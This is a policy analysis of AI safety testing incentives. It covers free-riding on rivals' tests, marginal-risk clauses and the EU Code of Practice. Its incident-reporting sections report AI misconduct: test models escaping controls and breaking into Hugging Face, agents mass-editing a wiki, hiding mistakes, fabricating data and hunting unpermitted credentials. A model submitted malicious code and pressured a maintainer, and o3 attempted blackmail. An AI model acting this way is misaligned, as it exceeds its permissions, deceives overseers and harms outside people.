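The simplest explanation is that some developers think their models are too weak to be dangerous. When the Future of Life Institute chose its companies in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the leaderboard the institute consulted. A developer in that position might put p below 6 percent and not test. It might have reached that estimate on its own, or by reasoning that a stronger model had already passed. The second case is crowding out. Relying on the stronger model's result may be sensible for dangers that grow with a model's abilities, such as help with designing a virus. It makes no sense for safeguards, since a weak model with poor safeguards may help with a harmful request that a stronger one refuses.

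Some developers may not expect a test to change what they do. Reviewers for the index found no procedure at xAI that linked a worrying result to a decision about release, and one reviewer called the company's thresholds "effectively non-binding." In mid-2026, China had no binding national rules that explicitly covered the most severe risks from advanced AI, so its developers had less legal reason to test for them.

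Developers may also fail to earn back what they spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses can then pay for further safety training of their own. They bear the cost when the chatbot misbehaves, so a safer model is worth more to them.

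The provider recovers only part of this value through its fees. Suppose that extra safety work would cost the provider $12 million and save its customers $20 million. If bargaining leaves the provider with half of the saving, it would earn $10 million, less than the work costs, so it doesn't do the work. This happens with only one provider, so it doesn't depend on competitors' results. The provider's business customers tend to do the opposite and spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each hopes to win customers from the others. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises spending, although a strict one lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic language and bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. It also concerns safety spending in general, not just testing.

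Competition can reduce testing more directly, because a lab that spends an extra month on tests may lose its lead. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries about such a race to the bottom. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, told the Future of Life Institute that the race had become more extreme and that companies had backed away from earlier safety commitments. A lab in a race might skip a test after seeing a rival's system card, but only because the card came with a new product, and it would have skipped the test even if the rival had released the model without publishing anything.

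Felstead's main concern is instead that labs that want to test models together may hold back for fear of breaking American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation were legal. Fear of antitrust law might explain why exchanges like the one in 2025 are rare, but it can't explain why some labs do so little testing of their own models, since that requires no agreement with a competitor.

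Felstead also lists avoiding redundant work among the benefits of sharing information. If labs run fewer tests after they begin to share their work, they may simply have stopped duplicating one another's methods. The drop is a bad sign if they have stopped examining their own models.

A study like Krieger's work on drug trials could help settle the question. It would record which tests each lab ran on successive models and check whether labs were more likely to drop a test after a similar model from another lab had passed it than after a very different one had. The results would be uncertain because there are so few frontier developers. A new law or a well-publicised accident could also change every lab's testing at once and hide any effect the labs had on each other.

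The most direct evidence would be a system card in which a developer cited a rival's result as its reason for omitting or adding a test. Most developers that skipped a test for this reason would probably not disclose it, because they would look careless. They would have less reason to hide it if a rule expressly allowed them to rely on other companies' models. The EU's Code of Practice allows this under certain conditions, and some developers' own safety frameworks let them adjust their requirements in response to what competitors do.

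## Company frameworks and the EU Code: relying on another developer's model

Some AI companies' safety frameworks allow them to weaken a safeguard after a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with less protection. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can skip outside tests of a new model if it is no riskier than an accepted reference model. In both cases, a fact about one model changes what a developer must do with another. These requirements are in writing, so outsiders can check what the rules would let a developer leave out.

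### Marginal-risk clauses

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. The baseline might be what people could do without AI, the models available in 2023, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks used a competitor's model as a baseline, openly or by implication. The paper is a brief written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London.

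The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. It applies when another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. But it must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

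Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar clause. If a competitor passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards." It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, the company may relax its security against theft for a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security."

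The other three companies build the comparison into their definitions of a dangerous model. Meta's most serious category covers a model only if a particular catastrophe would not happen without it. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Amazon looks for help beyond what public research and existing tools provide, and those tools might include other companies' models.

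OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its framework. It was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced Astra's "Critical" rating in *Path to Astra*.

None of these clauses excuses a company from testing its own models. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers before release, whatever its competitors have done. The framework covers minor updates only if they turn out unexpectedly capable, so OpenAI can save some work by relying on its own earlier models. Google DeepMind came closer to making its tests depend on competitors. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and those protocols arguably included tests. Williams and colleagues note that it removed this line in September.

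A clause about safeguards can still affect how much a test is worth. In the first section's example, a developer turned down even a free test because its framework would have required it to buy an expensive safeguard after a bad result. If a marginal-risk clause removed that requirement, the developer would no longer have a reason to avoid the test. But it would also have no reason to pay for the test, because no result would lead it to buy the safeguard.

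### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the old clause that let it retreat, which it has less need for now that its promises are weaker. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, it recommends that once AI can replace Anthropic's entire research staff, developers protect their models from theft even by leading states. Its own plans for that point include ambitious security research and close monitoring of all its AI development, but it does not promise to meet the recommended standard alone.

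Anthropic may justify a decision partly by citing the risks from other developers' models. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

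*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, favours honesty about such constraints over commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react.

Competitors can also raise Anthropic's requirements. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that the model is safe, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own models if necessary. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay its models.

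These commitments give competitors a reason to publish their safeguards, because Anthropic has no evidence to act on if they keep them secret. But the commitment to match other competitors doesn't apply if even one of them is careless. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies.

### Why companies want this option

The companies mainly argue that a safeguard on one model does little good if people can get the same dangerous help from another. OpenAI reasons that a competitor's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce the risk. Anthropic argued in 2025 that it would add little to the danger in that situation.

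Anthropic now describes this as a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said in July 2026 that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running them. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about bearing such costs when their competitors don't, although no framework gives this as a reason.

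A marginal-risk clause compares a developer with a competitor that has fallen behind on safety, which is an unusual comparison outside AI. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had more fatal crashes. European transport regulators use good practice as the benchmark, under a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

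### What a company would have to verify

To use such a clause responsibly, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that copying those safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks do not explain how companies would do any of this.

A competitor's model is hard to assess because developers struggle to assess even their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's published results may also be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that are not comparable. A company that overestimates a competitor's model could weaken its own safeguards unjustifiably.

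It is also hard to confirm that a competitor's safeguards are weak. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider using the model may not notice others. Two companies can achieve the same protection by different methods, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its answers. A company therefore risks overlooking a competitor's safeguards and removing its own.

Even if the company is right about both, weakening its safeguards may add more risk than it expects. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon. Sixty know that a rival's model will provide it, and the other 40 know only the company's better-known model. If the company removes its safeguards, the number of people who can get help rises from 60 to 100. Removing them adds little risk only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.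 Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely.

The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault puts a second group of users at risk. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent.

Small increases can also accumulate. If five companies in turn each accept 10 percent more risk than the industry already poses, the total rises by 61 percent, although each company can truthfully call its own step modest. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the competitor it cites would prevent it from becoming the least safe company, but OpenAI could still move most of the way towards that competitor's standard.

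A court might not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues compare AI companies to the owners of five asbestos mines. The same person worked at all five, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable anyway.

### A reason to test competitors' models

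A marginal-risk clause can give a company a reason to test other developers' models, because the company has to verify the facts the clause depends on. Suppose a lab's safeguard costs $15 million and a weaker one would cost $3 million. Tests of a competitor's model cost $5 million and have a 20 percent chance of showing that the lab is allowed to switch to the weaker safeguard. The expected saving is $2.4 million, so the lab doesn't run the tests. If the competitor then publishes a system card that suggests its safeguards are poor, and the lab raises its estimate to 50 percent, the expected saving rises to $6 million and the tests become worthwhile.

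This is crowding in, but the lab does the extra testing on its competitor's model and may learn nothing new about its own. The lab saves money only if it finds that the other model is dangerous and poorly protected, so it has a reason to search harder for dangers than for safeguards. An independent tester would not have this bias.

OpenAI would have to share information to support its claim, so the public might learn something from the tests, and so might attackers. Announcing that a competitor's model offers dangerous help with weaker protection would show attackers where to find it, so the competitor would need time to fix the problem before the announcement. A company also has an incentive to test only if it takes its own conditions seriously. A lab that just read the competitor's system card and lowered its own safeguards would also save the $5 million.

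### How the EU Code treats similar models

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks," such as help with biological weapons and large cyber attacks. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The rules on relying on another model are in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mostly in Appendix 2.

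A developer starts by choosing a safe reference model, which has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It went on the market before the Commission published the chapter, or it has since completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
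- Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer must then show that its new model is similarly safe or safer. It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of the dangerous skill, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. Where information is missing or measurements are uncertain, it must allow a wide safety margin.

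A model can qualify for one risk and not for another, so a developer might skip outside tests for biological weapons but still need them for cyber attacks. If it succeeds, its duties change as follows:

| Duty under the Code | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before release, including with the developer's own tests | Remains |
| Have independent outsiders test the model before release | Falls away for that risk |
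| Give independent outsiders free access for testing after release | Falls away for that risk |
| Send the AI Office a report by the time of release | Remains, and must justify the comparison |
| Update the report every six months if the model is among the developer's most capable | Falls away if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| Publish a summary of the report where this helps to assess or reduce risks | Falls away |

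The exemption therefore mainly affects outside testing and publication. The developer must still run the short comparison tests and tell the AI Office about any new evidence that seriously undermines its case for the model's safety, such as a serious incident with a similar model. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

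The loss of outside tests could still matter. The developer and the AI Office would be relying on the developer's own comparison, and outside testers might have found a danger that the developer's short tests missed. The developer would also not have to publish a summary, so the public would see less and other labs would have less to learn from, much as traders who rely on the price in the Grossman-Stiglitz model add no information to it.

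Small differences could also accumulate. Appendix 2 does not expressly prevent a developer from using a similarly safe model as the reference for its next one. If each new model were slightly more capable than the last, the fifth might differ noticeably from the only one that outsiders had tested. The developer would have to argue each time that the increase made no material difference, and the AI Office could reject the argument.

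### Why a rival's system card isn't enough

The main obstacle to relying on a competitor's model is the requirement to know the reference model well. The Code presumes that a developer knows its own models well enough, but it presumes the same about another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need to do the full risk assessment itself, including the parameters. Competitors almost never share the parameters of their most advanced models, which are among their most valuable secrets.

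Suppose a lab that has signed the Code develops a model that scores 50 percent on the virology test, where GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent. The lab reads OpenAI's system card and wants to use Astra as its reference model for biological risk so that it can skip outside tests. Assume OpenAI has completed the Code's risk assessment for Astra and sent the AI Office its report.

The lab doesn't have Astra's parameters, and the system card leaves out OpenAI's detailed biological attack scenarios and part of its internal report on safeguards. The lab therefore can't rely on the presumption and would have to argue that the card contains enough information. It would then need a wide safety margin, partly because OpenAI may have used different prompts and software. If the lab allowed ten points for these differences, its model would have to score 45.8 percent or less to pass, and it would fail.

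A lower score alone would not show that the lab's model poses less risk. A model that scored 40 percent but was easy to jailbreak might help more would-be attackers than a better-protected model that scored 55.8 percent. The lab can't rule this out without knowing how well Astra's safeguards work compared with its own.

The lab must therefore find qualified outside testers. The Code has one other exception, for developers that search early and still can't appoint any, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

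If the lab had an older model of its own that scored 52 percent, had the same safeguards and had already passed outside tests, it could probably rely on that model instead. This would not be free-riding, because the lab paid for the earlier assessment itself. The lab in the previous section's example would have relied on a rival's clean result once it put the similarity above about 0.71, but under the Code it would need evidence that the models were that similar.

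The system card would still be useful to the lab. The European Commission's chapter requires developers to gather model-independent information, for instance by reviewing research and studying other models on the market, and to use it in designing their tests. It also encourages them to share test methods and infrastructure. Under the Code, a lab can therefore easily reuse a competitor's methods, though it would struggle to rely on the competitor's results.

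### Older and open-weight models

The rule for models already on the market in July 2025 is more generous. The experts who drafted the chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. OpenAI could use o3 as a reference model even if nobody had assessed it under the Code, as long as OpenAI had no reasonable grounds for thinking o3's risks unacceptable. o3 sometimes attempted blackmail in Anthropic's tests, which a critic might cite as such grounds, but the Code does not specify how much evidence is enough to disqualify a model.

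A new frontier model can't use this route because it would score higher than o3, so the route is more useful for smaller, cheaper models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The drafters wrote the chapter for only about five to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this mark within a few years. Exempting a model far from the frontier from some duties may be reasonable, although its safety then depends on whether the old reference model was as safe as the Code assumes.

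A developer is most likely to rely on a competitor's model if it is open-weight, because anyone can download such a model, run the same tests on it and try to remove its safeguards. The developer might also need to know how the other company trained the model. A recent open-weight model would also need to have gone through the Code's risk assessment, which rules out many models from companies that have not signed. A developer that met these conditions would save on outside testers, but it would hardly be free-riding, since it would have tested its competitor's model as well as its own.

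The Code is much less demanding about theft. A developer doesn't have to follow its security rules for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The open-weight model need not be safe, and the developer need not know how its maker trained it. The rationale, as in Google DeepMind's clause, is that a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free.

The exemption works best if the open-weight model is better at everything. If it were stronger overall but weaker at virology, someone might still want to steal the other model for that skill. The exemption could also give developers a reason to test open-weight models closely, because they can't use the exemption without knowing which model is stronger. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may make a similar comparison for safeguards against misuse and accidents.

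### Signatories, enforcement and use

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act if it covers their models, and must show in some other way that they do.

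A developer that misuses Appendix 2 is most likely to face questions from the AI Office, which receives its full report and can ask for more samples of test results. As adopted in 2024, the Act also lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office has to judge the comparison largely from the developer's own evidence, since the exemption removes the outside tests that could contradict it.

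OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes part of the exemption. OpenAI commits to consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it will not consider an update necessary if a model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The framework names neither a model to which this applies nor a reference model, so it is evidence that OpenAI intends to use the exemption but not that it has relied on a competitor's model. OpenAI also commits to run a set of automated tests before releasing any model the framework covers.

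Outsiders would find it hard to learn how often developers use Appendix 2, because the justification goes to the AI Office and a developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to publish even a summary. Without revealing trade secrets, the AI Office could publish how many models qualified each year, for which risks, and how many relied on another company's model.

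## Incident reports: from cyber attacks to AI agents

A developer can also learn from a competitor's failures. An incident report describes harm or a near miss involving an AI model. A developer may give the report to the public, an authority or other developers. Companies have exchanged similar reports about cyber attacks for decades. In 2001, 19 large American technology companies announced a center for sharing information about attacks and ways to stop them. Economists soon began to ask whether members of such groups would spend less on their own security.

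### When shared reports replace spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two companies that each want to prevent break-ins. Each spends money on security and passes a fraction f of what it learns to the other. In the simplest version, information from the partner works exactly as well as the company's own spending. If company 1 would spend x₁* on its own, and company 2 spends x₂, company 1 now spends

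x₁ = x₁* − f × x₂

Suppose each partner would spend $10 million alone, and f is one half. When they share information, each spends $6.67 million, receives information worth $3.33 million from the other, and is exactly as secure as before. This is pure crowding out, like the effect of a steadier share supply in the Grossman-Stiglitz model.

Sharing can also make companies more secure, even though they spend less. Suppose a break-in would cost a company $100 million, and the chance of one is

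1 / ((1 + x)(1 + y))

where x is the company's own spending and y is the information it receives, both in millions of dollars. On its own, the company spends $9 million and has a 10 percent chance of a break-in. If two such companies share everything, each spends about $3.6 million and the chance falls to about 4.6 percent.

But Gordon and colleagues also give an example in which security gets worse. Without shared information, a company spends about $1.70 million on security, and the last $140,000 more than halves its risk. When it receives information that halves the risk for free, it stops spending that $140,000, and the chance of a break-in rises slightly, from about 0.185 to 0.194 percent.

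Whether the company ends up safer depends on how much an extra dollar of its own protection achieves once it has the shared information. Suppose the company cuts its spending until it is only as secure as it was before. If an extra dollar would now reduce the risk by more than it used to, the company has cut too far, so it will spend more and end up safer than before. If an extra dollar would reduce the risk by less, the company will cut further and end up less safe.

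In all of these examples, the companies' total costs, including expected losses from break-ins, fall. The paper therefore concludes that enforced sharing raises welfare, but it leaves out harm to anyone outside the group. In the example where security gets worse, if each break-in also cost customers 20 times what it cost the company, the customers' extra losses would exceed the company's savings.

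Companies also spend too little for the group as a whole, because each doesn't count the benefit to the others. If the two companies that spend $3.6 million each spent about $4.8 million instead, each one's total cost would fall from about $8.3 million to $7.8 million.

Companies that can choose how much to share have a reason to share nothing. Suppose one of the companies that spend $6.67 million stops sharing while its partner continues. The partner has to spend the full $10 million again. It then has more to pass on, so the company that stopped sharing needs to spend only $5 million. If both stop, each spends $10 million again. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each company for its partner's actual losses, minus the average loss if both had shared and spent the right amounts. Each company would then care about its partner's security, but somebody would have to verify the losses and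 know how spending affects each company's risk.

### When shared reports encourage spending

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a different result by including customers. In their model, two competitors sell similar products, and customers prefer a company they consider secure. Customers trust a company more if its competitor shares information with it, especially if the competitor invests a lot in security. Both companies can then charge more, so they compete less on price. When one shares or invests more, the other does the same.

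This crowding in depends on how customers react. News of a break-in could leak from the sharing group and drive customers away, so the companies never share everything. If sharing made customers more nervous overall, the companies would share nothing. Crowding in also requires that a competitor's investment not draw too many customers away from the company.

Shared reports can also lead a company to invest sooner. Suppose a $5 million defense would save a company $12 million if a new kind of attack is common and $1 million if it is rare, and both are equally likely. Buying the defense now gains the company $1.5 million on average. Waiting a year to find out how common the attack is gains it $3.5 million on average, minus its losses in the meantime, so it waits if it expects those losses to be below $2 million. If other companies' reports show today that the attack is common, it buys the defense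 today. Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou made a similar argument in a 2015 article. The US Securities and Exchange Commission cited the article when it required publicly traded companies to disclose cyber incidents, according to the University of Maryland School of Public Policy.

Economists disagree about how competition affects information sharing. Gal-Or and Ghose find that sharing is more valuable in competitive industries, because companies there have more to gain from softening price competition. In *Cyberattacks, Operational Disruption, and Investment in Resilience Measures*, August, Noh and colleagues (2025) find that companies share voluntarily only when competition is weak and an attack would be very disruptive. A members-only rule, under which companies must contribute to receive anything, can lead more of them to share, but it fails when competition is intense. Mandatory disclosure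 can help when protection is expensive, but it can make society much worse off when protection is cheaper.

AI developers compete intensely, so August and colleagues' model gives little reason to expect them to share voluntarily. There are also few of them, and *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) finds that members-only sharing is easier to sustain in larger groups, because a company that stays out loses access to more information. A group of five or six labs would have less information to withhold from a company that refused to contribute.

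It is not always a loss when a company spends less on its own security, because some of that spending only diverts attackers to other targets. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who choose among many targets and finds that each target spends too much on its own defenses. The paper also argues that companies contribute too little to shared systems for detecting attacks, but it argues this by analogy with its main model and does not derive it.

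### Who contributes

The US government has run a free exchange of warnings about cyber attacks, called Automated Indicator Sharing, since 2016. Companies and agencies can receive warnings without contributing any, and most do. Only two of 188 participants contributed in 2017, and nine of 252 in 2018, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

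Free-riding may explain these numbers, but the auditors also found practical obstacles. Some participants had incompatible file formats, others wanted training, and the agency that ran the exchange had no dedicated staff for it. The warnings weren't very useful either. Eleven of 17 participants told the auditors that the warnings lacked the background needed to decide what to do. The audit shows that most participants received warnings without sharing any, but it did not measure whether the exchange led them to spend less on their own security.

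Such an exchange can depend heavily on a few contributors. In 2022, a government participant that had supplied about nine million warnings left, and the annual total fell from 9.9 million to 0.8 million. By 2024 the total had recovered to more than ten million, but one cybersecurity platform supplied 89 percent of the warnings available to all participants (DHS OIG, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, 2025). The platform passes on warnings from its own customers. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of participants fell by 65 percent.

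### OpenAI's incident reports

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their intended controls and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On September 4, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also written posts on external websites, including roughly 17,000 on a German wiki for software developers that people had hardly edited in a decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had kept this episode from the public and promised a framework for reporting such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

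On September 16 the company published its new procedure and six more cases. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models hid mistakes, made up data, looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites. Some also exchanged messages between training environments that were supposed to be separate. The earliest case dated from October 2025, 11 months before the public heard about it.

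Under the new procedure, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs no further investigation, and within 12 if it needs a minor one. Complex cases, especially those that involve other organisations, can take longer. OpenAI may publish a first notice before finishing an investigation, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

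Much of this information is model-independent. A lab that reads about agents exchanging messages between separate environments can check whether its own agents do the same. An incident report is bad news by definition, so it is less likely than a good test score to reassure a rival lab enough to skip a test. It can make a test more valuable to a lab that had thought its own model was safe.

Labs could still free-ride on the search for new kinds of failure. A lab that expects its competitors to find and publish the next surprising failure has less reason to look for it, much as in Gordon and colleagues' model. OpenAI pays for the monitoring and investigation and bears the embarrassment, while its competitors learn the lesson for free.

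How much readers learn from an incident report depends on how detailed it is. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that voluntary incident databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Without this, outsiders may not be able to tell why an agent misbehaved. Participants in the government's cyber exchange had a similar complaint. Less detailed collections are still useful as lists of things to test for. One evaluator's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone.

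Labs can also share incidents privately. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that in March 2025 announced an agreement to share information. Felstead notes that very few details about how the agreement works are public, so outsiders can't tell whether all six contribute.

### The British institute's cyber test

During a cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, had given the model internet access and run it without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute says no harm resulted, but the test led it to suspend its riskiest experiments.

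Other labs can learn from this report even if their models are very different from Claude. Any lab that runs cyber tests with internet access can check whether its models could reach real people, and it may decide to pay for tighter controls. Those controls make each test safer but more expensive, so a report about a test that went wrong could lead some labs to test less.

There is little public evidence that other developers ran new tests because of these incidents. OpenAI told Axios that it wanted to develop common disclosure criteria with other developers, but Fried and Sabin mention no new test at a competitor. A developer would have less reason to hide an extra test than a dropped one, but it might not explain what prompted the extra test. A lab could also have searched its records for similar behavior without announcing the search.

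### Who sees the reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

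The law covers harm from a catastrophe, and deaths and injuries from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Many of OpenAI's cases would probably not qualify. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events," meaning the wiki episode and others like it.

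Competitors learn little from incident reports filed under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents without identifying the companies.

The EU's Code of Practice covers a wider range of harm, and its deadlines depend on the type. Under Commitment 9 of the European Commission's safety chapter, a developer has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to people's health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

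The developer then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must analyse the causes, including any safeguards that failed, and describe related patterns such as near misses. The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. EU law requires these bodies to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the Code does not require developers to send the reports to competitors.

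| Arrangement | Deadline for a first report | Who receives it | What competitors see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's voluntary procedure | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public | Whatever OpenAI publishes |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | State authorities | An anonymous annual summary |
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and national authorities | Nothing, unless somebody publishes it |

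Competitors can't free-ride on confidential reports, but they also get no warning from them. An authority could partly solve this problem by warning competitors without naming the company that reported the incident. The company would have less reason to worry that sharing would drive customers away, although competitors might still guess which company was involved. In the American cyber exchange, government analysts already remove personal and other sensitive details before they distribute warnings.

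Requiring companies to report what they find can discourage them from looking, as may have happened with industrial chemicals. The EU Code reduces this risk by also requiring developers to monitor their models after release and keep records that could help explain a later incident.

### When a rival's incident creates work

Under Measure 7.6 of the EU Code, an incident with one developer's model can require another developer to update its report on its own model. A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. One of the Code's examples is a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, which could be a competitor's.

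Under Measure 1.2, the developer then has to repeat the full risk assessment, though it can reuse any part of the earlier one that still holds. It identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are still acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. It has a reasonable time to do this, and then five business days to give the AI Office the updated report.

Suppose one of five labs with similar models publishes a report of a serious incident, and a new assessment costs $2 million. Under Measure 7.6, the other four labs have to spend a total of $8 million. If each of their models has a 10 percent chance of having the same flaw, and the flaw would do $50 million of harm in each affected model, finding and fixing it would prevent an average of $20 million of harm across the four labs. The labs might not have spent the money voluntarily if most of that harm fell on the public. Measure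 7.6 can therefore increase testing both when a lab would otherwise have relied on its competitors and when it would have ignored harm to outsiders.

The rule is weaker if developers can easily deny that their models are similar. A lab that wants to avoid a new assessment will emphasise the differences between its model and the one that failed. But the same lab might emphasise the similarities when it seeks an exemption from outside tests under Appendix 2. If it had used a competitor's model as its reference, it could hardly dismiss a later incident with that model by claiming that the two were too different.

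A larger weakness is that a developer can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard of. While OpenAI kept the wiki episode to itself, its competitors had no reason to check their models for the same behavior. A confidential report to the AI Office would not have changed that unless the office had warned them. The two parts of the Code would work better together if a serious incident also led to a short public notice, detailed enough for other developers to tell whether their models might have the same problem.

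## The Claude Mythos warning: disclosure that may speed up a rival

Competitors can learn from a public warning which danger to look for. If only a very advanced model could pose that danger, they also learn something about how advanced the developer's models are, and they may respond by working faster. Anthropic issued a warning of this kind on April 7, 2026.

### The announcement

Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing attacks that exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

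Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. One launch partner, Google, develops competing models.

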